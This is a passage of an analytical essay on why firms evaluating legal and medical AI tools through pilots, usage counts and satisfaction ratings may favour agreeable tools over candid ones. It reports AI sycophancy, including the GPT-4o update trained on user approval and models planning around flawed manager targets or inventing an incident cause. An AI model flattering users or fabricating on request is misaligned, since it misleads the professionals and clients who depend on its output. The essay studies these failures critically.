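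BCLP's "accuracy" may mean that the tool's own answers were right. A tool can answer legal queries well and still fail to point out mistakes in a lawyer's memo, and summarising a document gives it little to disagree with. A firm that compares products on the same tasks can also test candour by including memos with known mistakes and counting how many each product points out.

Lawyers' opinions may also matter less than these accounts imply. In *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey*, Asplund interviewed an unnamed manager who runs AI pilots. The manager said that large firms choose Harvey over Legora mainly because clients ask for it by name, not because the product is better. This is one person's view on a site that publishes research for investors, but it suggests that a client can override the preferences of both the firm and its lawyers.

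Health services also use staff surveys to judge AI. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* evaluated software that writes up consultations in a network of emergency departments. Clinicians' average score on a standard workload index fell from 72.1 before the software arrived to 31.9 eight weeks afterwards. Only 15 of 329 active clinicians answered the second survey, and all 15 used the software, so the average left out anyone who had tried it and given up. Software of this kind doesn't contradict clinicians, but if a hospital evaluated a candid tool in the same way, it would not hear from those who had stopped using the tool because it challenged them.

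*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* describes a similar evaluation in nine of the NHS's Talking Therapies services, which treat common mental health problems. It surveyed 131 practitioners about their wellbeing, performance and mental effort. Their answers can show whether they felt better prepared, but not whether they made fewer mistakes. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Outpatient Primary Care*, found that most studies of AI as a thinking aid in primary care were pilots or simulations, and few looked at what happened to patients. Penda's studies are an exception because they counted errors in care as well as asking staff what they thought.

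Law seems to be at a similar stage. Harvey described the two years to 2026 as a time of getting AI through security reviews and into use on real matters, and called measuring AI's effects on quality "the next chapter".

### Counting prompts

After a firm pays for licences, the easiest thing to measure is how often staff use them. Shoosmiths, a British law firm, promised its staff a £1 million bonus pot if they collectively sent a million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot in a financial year. Legal Futures' *Major firm offers staff £1m bonus for million AI prompts* reports that the firm planned to publish usage figures internally every month, and that four prompts per person per working day would comfortably exceed the target. Staff reached the target four months early, according to the Law Gazette.

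The bonus works out at £1 a prompt, whatever the prompt achieved. A lawyer who asks Copilot to look for mistakes in an email and corrects three of them adds as much to the count as one who asks whether the email sounds impressive. A lawyer who has to ask again because the first answer was wrong adds more. Shoosmiths says that Copilot does not do work requiring legal training, so most of these prompts probably carried little risk. City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm's bonus pot* reports that the firm has since set aside another £1 million, this time linked to an accreditation programme and the quality of people's use.

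High usage is also weak evidence that a tool is accurate. *MDEF-AI*, which proposes a way of evaluating clinical AI, cites a study by Beede and others in which the quality of "human-machine teaming", or how well people and the system worked together, predicted adoption better than the system's technical performance did.

Vendors can lose customers when usage is low. Law360's *CoCounsel Loses Some Early Adopters As Competition Grows* cites a survey in which only about one in four firms with the core version of CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, had fully deployed it, compared with nearly half of the firms with LexisNexis's rival, Lexis+ AI. Some early customers have stopped using CoCounsel, including McGuireWoods, which is rolling out both Harvey and Legora but says it could return. Such losses give vendors a reason to keep users content, but these figures are not evidence about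 candour, because firms drop tools for many reasons, including price and speed.

### What a lawyer sees in two weeks

A short pilot is a poor way to judge a candid tool, even if the lawyers judge it fairly, because more of them are likely to waste time on a false flag than to benefit from a correct one. Suppose each lawyer uses the tool from the original example on ten memos. She has a 63% chance of receiving at least one false flag but only a 26% chance of receiving a correct one, because she is wrong in 5% of cases and the tool finds 60% of those errors. Since she acts on only half the correct flags, her chance of correcting a mistake because of the tool is about 14%.

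Even that lawyer may not realise how much the tool saved her. She spent the hour on clause 14 during the pilot, but the lawsuit she avoided would have come years later, if at all. An agreeable tool adds no such delay during the pilot, and any mistake it lets through stays hidden until after the firm has signed the contract for the tool.

The most skilled lawyers may give the tool the lowest satisfaction scores, because a smaller share of the flags they receive are correct. A firm that gives their opinions the most weight is therefore relying mainly on the people the tool helps least.

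Ratings are still useful. Lawyers can tell a firm that a tool is slow or confusing, and if they complain that most of its flags are wrong, they may well be right.

### Designs that make people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment on cognitive forcing functions, features that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The results suggest that the designs that protect people best from AI's mistakes may also be the ones they like least. Flags guard against the user's errors instead of the AI's, but they demand the same kind of effort.

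The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that was low in it. A simulated AI made suggestions, and in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change that choice. The last design is the closest to a flag on a finished memo.

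| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
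| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People in the forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs that reduced over-reliance the most got the least favourable ratings. The ratings in the table support this only weakly, because the forcing designs' lower scores on trust and on wish to use the system could be due to chance. Only the difference in complexity was statistically significant.

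The rest of the evidence comes from correlations across individual users. People who trusted the AI and wanted to use it frequently tended to do worse when it was wrong. The AI's design may not be the cause, since a trusting person will probably both rate an AI highly and follow its bad advice. The consequence for a buyer is similar either way, because the users who gave the best ratings tended to be those the AI had misled most.

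Forcing people to think raised their overall score by only one point. They did 19 points better on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which alone would have added nearly 5 points overall, so they seem to have lost most of that gain by resisting the AI when it was right. A firm would benefit from such a design only if wrong advice does more damage than good advice prevents, or if its tool is often wrong.

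### Later experiments

Newer results are mixed on whether these designs work, and they do not always show a conflict between what works and what people like. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft, and the researchers had put a mistake into three of the plans. Before judging the work, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

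People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered changes accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who did no such exercise. People who did both exercises gave the highest ratings for helpfulness, although doing both did not detectably reduce over-reliance. People found looking for assumptions less demanding than doing both. If looking for assumptions does reduce over-reliance, asking people what helped would not have identified it as the most effective exercise.

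Even that is uncertain, because the study's analyses gave conflicting results. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that looking for assumptions was associated with lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly than doing no exercise. The unadjusted difference was in the opposite direction.

Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among participants with a low need for cognition, meaning those who do not enjoy hard thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that forcing helped more among people who enjoy hard thinking. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), having the AI ask users questions increased their engagement but reduced their trust in it, which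 is closer to the original pattern.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of slowing down a chatbot, including one that limited its replies to a single sentence and one that made users hold down four keys to read them. The 24 participants took longer and reported more work with all six designs than with an ordinary chatbot, but they also felt that the text was more their own. A firm that asked its pilot users about ownership as well as ease might therefore rank chatbots differently.

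Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Drag or Traction* (2026) observed six designers using an AI deliberately made less smooth. One designer called it "like a game" and another found it "liberating". A third, who had copied the AI's words unchanged when there were no obstacles, rejected the obstacles outright. Six people can only illustrate the point, but a firm that dropped the features its least careful users disliked would remove the ones they most need.

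It may be possible to use the interruption only when it helps. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people had to wait ten seconds before deciding, but only when they rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10. Their decisions became more accurate, and they were less likely to rely on the AI when they should not have. A law firm could not ask an associate to rate her trust in the tool before every memo, but it could probably estimate it from how quickly she accepts the tool's answers.

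### The limit that exit sets

A firm can ignore its staff's ratings and install a strict tool, but it then risks staff taking their work to other tools. Any employee can open a personal account, and doctors can use a free service funded by advertisers.

In the model, the candid tool from the original example gains the firm $83.75 a case but costs the professional $5. A milder version that flags only 40% of errors, with a false-flag rate of 2%, gains the firm $58.05 a case and the professional $1.10 at the same heed rate. The candid tool is better for the firm if professionals use it for every case. But if they take more than about 31% of their cases to a personal tool that always agrees with them, the firm does better with the milder version. The 31% figure leaves out the risk that personal tools pose to clients' confidential documents.

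This limits how much contradiction a firm can impose, though the limit varies between professionals. Some people leave a tool for a more critical one. Some of the Reddit users that Noshin and colleagues studied reported that Claude or Gemini criticised what ChatGPT had praised. A lawyer who wants more criticism than the firm's tool gives may open a personal account.

### How approval entered GPT-4o

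Vendors run pilots too. Before OpenAI releases an updated model in ChatGPT, it gives the update to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their usage. A firm running a pilot gets much the same information from its staff and can make the same mistake.

OpenAI used users' approval both as a reward in training the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and in deciding to launch it. Approval at launch was therefore a weak check on the training, because if the ratings had made the model too agreeable, the people trying it would probably have liked it.

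OpenAI also ran automated tests, which generally looked good, but none of those that decide a launch measured sycophancy. The staff who tried the model by hand were not specifically looking for it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite a few testers' doubts and later described this as the wrong call. A law firm would be in the same position if one careful partner distrusted a tool that the other 45 lawyers in its pilot had scored highly.

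Within two days of completing the rollout, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It first changed the model's standing instructions, which took effect quickly, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to block launches over bad behaviour even when user tests look good, and to invite volunteers to try some models early.

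In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would give more to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later learn that the advice was bad, but it helps less in work where they never find out. An associate could be satisfied for years with a tool that had never mentioned clause 14, but that wouldn't mean the firm was satisfied.

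Users can also push a vendor back towards agreeableness. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable, and after a backlash the company said it would make later versions "warmer and friendlier", according to Computer Weekly's *How can enterprise AI be made less sycophantic?*. A warmer tone need not bring more agreement on substance, but the two are easy to confuse when users complain about both at once. Computer Weekly argues that less sycophancy would reduce profits because most generative AI makes money from engagement. That argument is weaker where a firm pays by the seat, since extra conversation brings in no extra revenue, but the vendor still needs staff to use the tool enough for the firm to renew.

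Some products that firms use run on models that also serve individuals. Penda's tool, for example, ran on GPT-4o. The vendor of a legal or medical product may therefore start with a model whose way of responding was shaped partly by people who wanted recipes or emotional support.

### Who controls the instructions

Standing instructions, which a model reads before each conversation, can change its behaviour considerably, so making it more candid doesn't require retraining. With Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instructions, for example, the model gave the right answer under pressure much more often. Some of the Reddit users that Noshin and colleagues studied did something similar for themselves by telling the chatbot to take on a persona or giving it blunt orders.

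A firm has to decide who writes the instructions that govern how candid its AI is. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. That suits a doctor who wants to be challenged, but a colleague who finds contradiction tiresome can use the same control to reduce it. A firm that wants candour would need an instruction that covers all its staff and that individuals cannot switch off. It should ask the vendor whether the product allows this, and whether anyone checks that the instruction still works when the underlying model changes.

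A firm running a pilot should also test the instruction to disagree, since it can make a model wrongly flag more problems, or keep flagging them after a user has produced the document that refutes them. The firm should expect lower ratings, like those that Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version received.

### What a firm could measure instead

The main alternatives to ratings and usage are the number of errors caught, the heed rate, the false-flag rate and a blind review of finished work. Each costs more than a survey and needs someone who knows the right answer.

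Errors are rare, so the best way to measure how many a tool catches is to plant them. If professionals are wrong in 5% of memos, a firm would have to read about 2,000 ordinary memos to find 100 errors. It could instead put 100 known mistakes into old memos and run them through each product. That would measure the share caught to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish a tool that finds 60% from one that finds 30%. The mistakes should resemble those that have cost the firm money.

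False flags are easier to measure, because correct memos are plentiful. With 200 of them, a firm could estimate a false-flag rate of 10% to within about 4 points, enough to tell it from a rate of 2%. The firm should look at this rate together with the share of errors caught, because a vendor can improve either one alone by making its tool flag more or less often.

The heed rate depends on people as well as the product, so the firm has to measure it in real work. In a pilot, lawyers know they are being watched, and they may find it easier to correct a planted mistake in a stranger's memo than a real one in their own. Once the tool is in use, a senior lawyer would have to read all 125 flags from the thousand memos in the original example and record how often colleagues acted on the correct ones and on the false ones.

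*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adds that researchers should look at how people engage with the advice, for example whether they spend time understanding it. In medicine, *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes indicators that don't require long follow-up of patients, including whether doses are correct, whether doctors avoid drugs that are unsafe for the patient, and when they override the AI.

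In a blind review, some staff work with the candid tool and others without it, and reviewers judge the finished work without knowing who used it. This is the most direct test of whether the tool improves the work, but it would be too large for many firms. If the tool reduced errors from 5% of memos to 3.5%, as in the example, the firm would need about 2,800 memos in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If errors were as common as they were at Penda, detecting a drop from 35% to 29% would take only about 950 in each group. A law firm might do better to rely on planted errors, or to pool its reviews with other firms that use the same product.

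Reviewers also need the evidence behind the work. In the Nigerian clinics, academics who read only the notes saw an improvement, but the doctors who had met the patients did not. Similarly, a reviewer who hasn't seen the amendment deleting clause 14 may think a memo that repeats the tool's warning about the clause is more careful than one that leaves it out.

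## When management wants agreement

In the model, the firm is the natural customer for candour because it bears 60% of the loss from an error and earns nothing when a mistake slips through. But some firms do earn money from missed mistakes. An investment bank may collect most of its fee only if a takeover goes ahead, and a note about clause 14 could stop it. A clinic that charges more for complicated visits makes more money when its software confirms that a visit was complicated.

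The model can include this if B stands for what the firm earns from an uncorrected error:

Firm's gain = e·d·h·(r·L − B) − k·(e·d + (1−e)·f)

With the original figures, the candid tool stops paying off for the firm once B passes about $5,600. If clients and insurers bore most of the loss and the firm only 10%, the limit would be about $580. This incentive can affect which tool the firm chooses even if nobody decides to hide mistakes, because managers only have to notice which product held up fewer deals during the pilot.

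Managers also use AI tools themselves, and then they are the ones the tool contradicts.

### Executives forecast a share price

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested how advice changed the forecasts of about 300 managers and executives. Each participant saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

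Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's were more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. The discussion group became less likely to do so.

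The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because all the forecasts were for one share, and the optimists would have been right if Nvidia had jumped that month. The change in confidence doesn't depend on the share price. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto and Rintel, 2025) reports a similar change among 300 people planning events. Those randomly assigned to receive AI advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

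Flattery may have had little to do with the advice ChatGPT gave the executives. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extend recent trends too far when they forecast returns, although individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, with too narrow a range. ChatGPT also had no current market data. A tool that ignored the executives' opinions might therefore have given them much the same advice.

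One explanation the researchers give for the discussion group's success is that people toned down extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive to their peers. Embarrassment makes a flag harder on the associate, but here it may have made the executives more accurate.

### What managers ask for

Senior people seem readier than their staff to defer to AI. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports an August survey by the research company Charter of 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. In it, 32.8% of executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of staff below them. In SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), 44% of 300 top American executives said they would override a decision they had planned because of what AI told them. SAP, which sells business software,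 paid for that survey. Both surveys rely on executives' own reports, and neither checked their behaviour.

An executive who would drop a plan on an AI's advice ought to be a good customer for candid AI, but the advice may depend on how she asks. TechTarget points out that senior executives hear little disagreement from employees and may carry their own view into the prompt, for example by asking the AI to explain why selling a division is correct. An executive who trusts that answer over her own judgement may be relying on a better-written version of her own view.

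Company founders, who often choose their own tools, may do the same. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a study in which founders' beliefs about their ventures shaped how they used AI, and the AI's answers then reinforced those beliefs. AI also may not improve managers' forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Kanis and others in which language models changed how widely and deeply people thought about strategic decisions but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when time was short.

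In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models flawed instructions of the kind a manager might write. One instruction defined "broad market adoption" of a product for the world's lonely people as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 all planned around that target, and only Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected. Another instruction demanded that half of a company's bottle customers switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed the same. Claude and Gemini challenged it outright, GPT-5.1 noted the contradiction but tried to make the goals workable, and DeepSeek complied. Only DeepSeek complied with an instruction to invent a cause for an incident.

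The study used one scenario for each kind of flaw, and vendors have since released newer models. Still, three of the four models refused to lie for a manager, and three accepted a silly target. A firm is much more likely to need help with silly targets than with requests to lie. The manager may not spot the problem by reading the plan. In a wider test of 30 business decisions, an AI judge scored plans as about equally practical whether or not the instructions behind them were ambiguous.

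Vendors can make AI systems less prone to agreeing with users if their customers want that. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), researchers tested AI systems that look up information in financial documents, and included users' preferences and beliefs in the questions. Performance dropped significantly in one set-up, but recovered when a second model filtered the question first. But an executive would have to want her opinion filtered out. The business psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic sees the same problem with human executive coaches, who often flatter their clients because it keeps them on the payroll, according to The Irish Times' *The hard truth about AI at work?*.

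### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies and auditors had paying clients who wanted good news long before AI vendors did. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging issuers, the companies that borrow. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds for different customers.

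In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

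Higher credit ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to those that charged investors, and interprets the rise in S&P's ratings as a sign that they were better informed. Similarly, if a firm's AI tool began to contradict it less often, the firm could not tell from that alone whether the tool had become more sycophantic or better.

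Charging investors for credit ratings doesn't remove the bias either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the paying investor's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Changing who pays may therefore only change the direction of the bias.

### Shopping for an auditor

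An auditor that seriously doubts whether a company can stay in business issues a going-concern opinion, which can hurt the company's share price and make borrowing harder. Opinion shopping means choosing or keeping an auditor because it is less likely to issue such an opinion. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* explains that regulators also worry about companies that look for an auditor who will accept a doubtful accounting method.

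Researchers can't observe the opinion a company would have received from an auditor it didn't choose. They use the company's finances and other data to estimate the opinions its old auditor and a new one would have given, and count the company as opinion shopping if it picked the more lenient auditor. A study of about 3,560 distressed American companies over nine years, published by the American Accounting Association, estimated that 57% shopped. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. Among the 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the rest.

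Some companies that seem to be shopping for a favorable audit opinion may be looking for a better auditor. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* looked at American companies that moved to a different office of the same audit firm. They got more favorable opinions, but they tended to choose offices that raised few false alarms, and their earnings figures were of higher quality than those of companies that didn't shop. A firm that drops an AI tool because most of its flags are false would look the same to an outsider as a firm that wants flattery.

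### What restrained them, and where the comparison fails

Ratings are worth little if investors stop believing them. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* presents the argument that no single fee could justify risking investors' trust, but also cites evidence that who pays affects ratings. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* puts more weight on reputation as a safeguard, and attributes distorted ratings mainly to regulators' reliance on them, for example to set how much capital banks must hold. But a reputation protects customers only while managers care about it. After the 2007 financial crisis, Moody's employees told Congress that the firm had put revenue and market share first after it went public.

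The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a regulator for auditors. Opinion shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, then returned to its old level. Companies that switched auditors to get a better opinion tended to go outside the four largest firms, and reputation and the threat of lawsuits seem to have influenced that choice. The smaller firms had less reputation to lose and took these clients despite the greater risk of being sued. Similarly, large AI vendors could refuse to make a tool more agreeable while smaller ones offer to do it.

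AI buyers have less reason to want flattery than buyers in the older markets. An issuer with an inflated rating gains at investors' expense, whereas a firm that gets a flattering valuation from its own tool mostly misleads itself. The older markets are a better guide when the firm shows the AI's output to somebody else, such as a client deciding on a deal or an insurer checking a bill.

In other ways AI is easier to abuse. A firm may be able to write the standing instructions for its AI tool, whereas auditors and rating agencies don't let clients instruct their staff. A manager can also start a new chatbot conversation without telling anyone, while American listed companies must disclose a change of auditor. Suppose the tool mentions the problem with clause 14 in 80% of new conversations. If the answers are independent, a manager who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one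 that doesn't mention it, and he may forward only that one.

### Professionals who ask for criticism

Sometimes the professional needs candour more than her firm does. In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues studied China, where companies publicly disclose which partner is in charge of their audit. They found that companies influenced audit firms to replace that partner, which suggests an audit firm can keep a client by replacing a strict partner.

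An associate under similar pressure might be glad of a candid tool. If a partner wants her memo to call the supply contract safe, she can show him the tool's note about clause 14. The log also supports her if someone above her ignores a flag, though it counts against her if she ignores one herself. In the model, a professional who bears 20% of each loss, perhaps because her licence is at stake, gains from the candid tool. A firm that bears 10% and earns $2,000 from each uncorrected error loses $21.25 a case by using it.

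Other professionals ask for criticism without pressure from above, for example by telling a chatbot to attack a draft as opposing counsel would. LaMontagne notes that users still do much of this adjustment through their prompts, although some AI companies now offer a choice of personalities. Criticism the associate requests, in private and when she has time, should cost her less than an interruption. If the other original figures stay the same, she comes out ahead once the cost of a flag falls from $100 to below $60.

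A chatbot told to attack a memo will probably find fault even with a sound one, so its objections are useful as a list of things to check but nearly useless for judging whether the memo is sound. It is unclear how many professionals use chatbots this way, and a simple count of prompts, such as the one behind Shoosmiths' bonus, would not show it.

### Which firms want candour most

A firm has the strongest interest in candid AI when it suffers the loss soon after an error, can trace that loss to a decision, and earns nothing from the error. The examples below are based on judgement rather than measurement.

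| Firm | Bears the loss soon? | Can trace it? | Earns from the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund trading its own money | Often within weeks | Yes, to a trade | No |
| Hospital with a fixed price per operation | Yes, if complications follow | Often | No |
| Law firm reviewing contracts | Often years later | Yes, if it keeps the file | Seldom |
| Clinic that sells medicine | Seldom, as most patients recover | Seldom | Sometimes |
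| Bank with a fee that depends on the deal | Seldom, as the client bears most of it | Sometimes | Yes |

Even at the fund, a trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit may want a tool that agrees with him, and so may the manager who hired him. The owners would then have more to gain from candour than the people who choose the software.

A firm can also change its position. If managers write down their forecasts and check them a month later, as the Nvidia researchers did, they will find out sooner who was wrong. A client can remove the bank's gain from a bad deal by paying a flat fee, much as Prendergast's manager could pay a flat salary. Clients could also ask to see the flags the tool raised on their own deal. This would be a small further step for some, who already ask law firms for Harvey by name, according to the manager who runs AI pilots.
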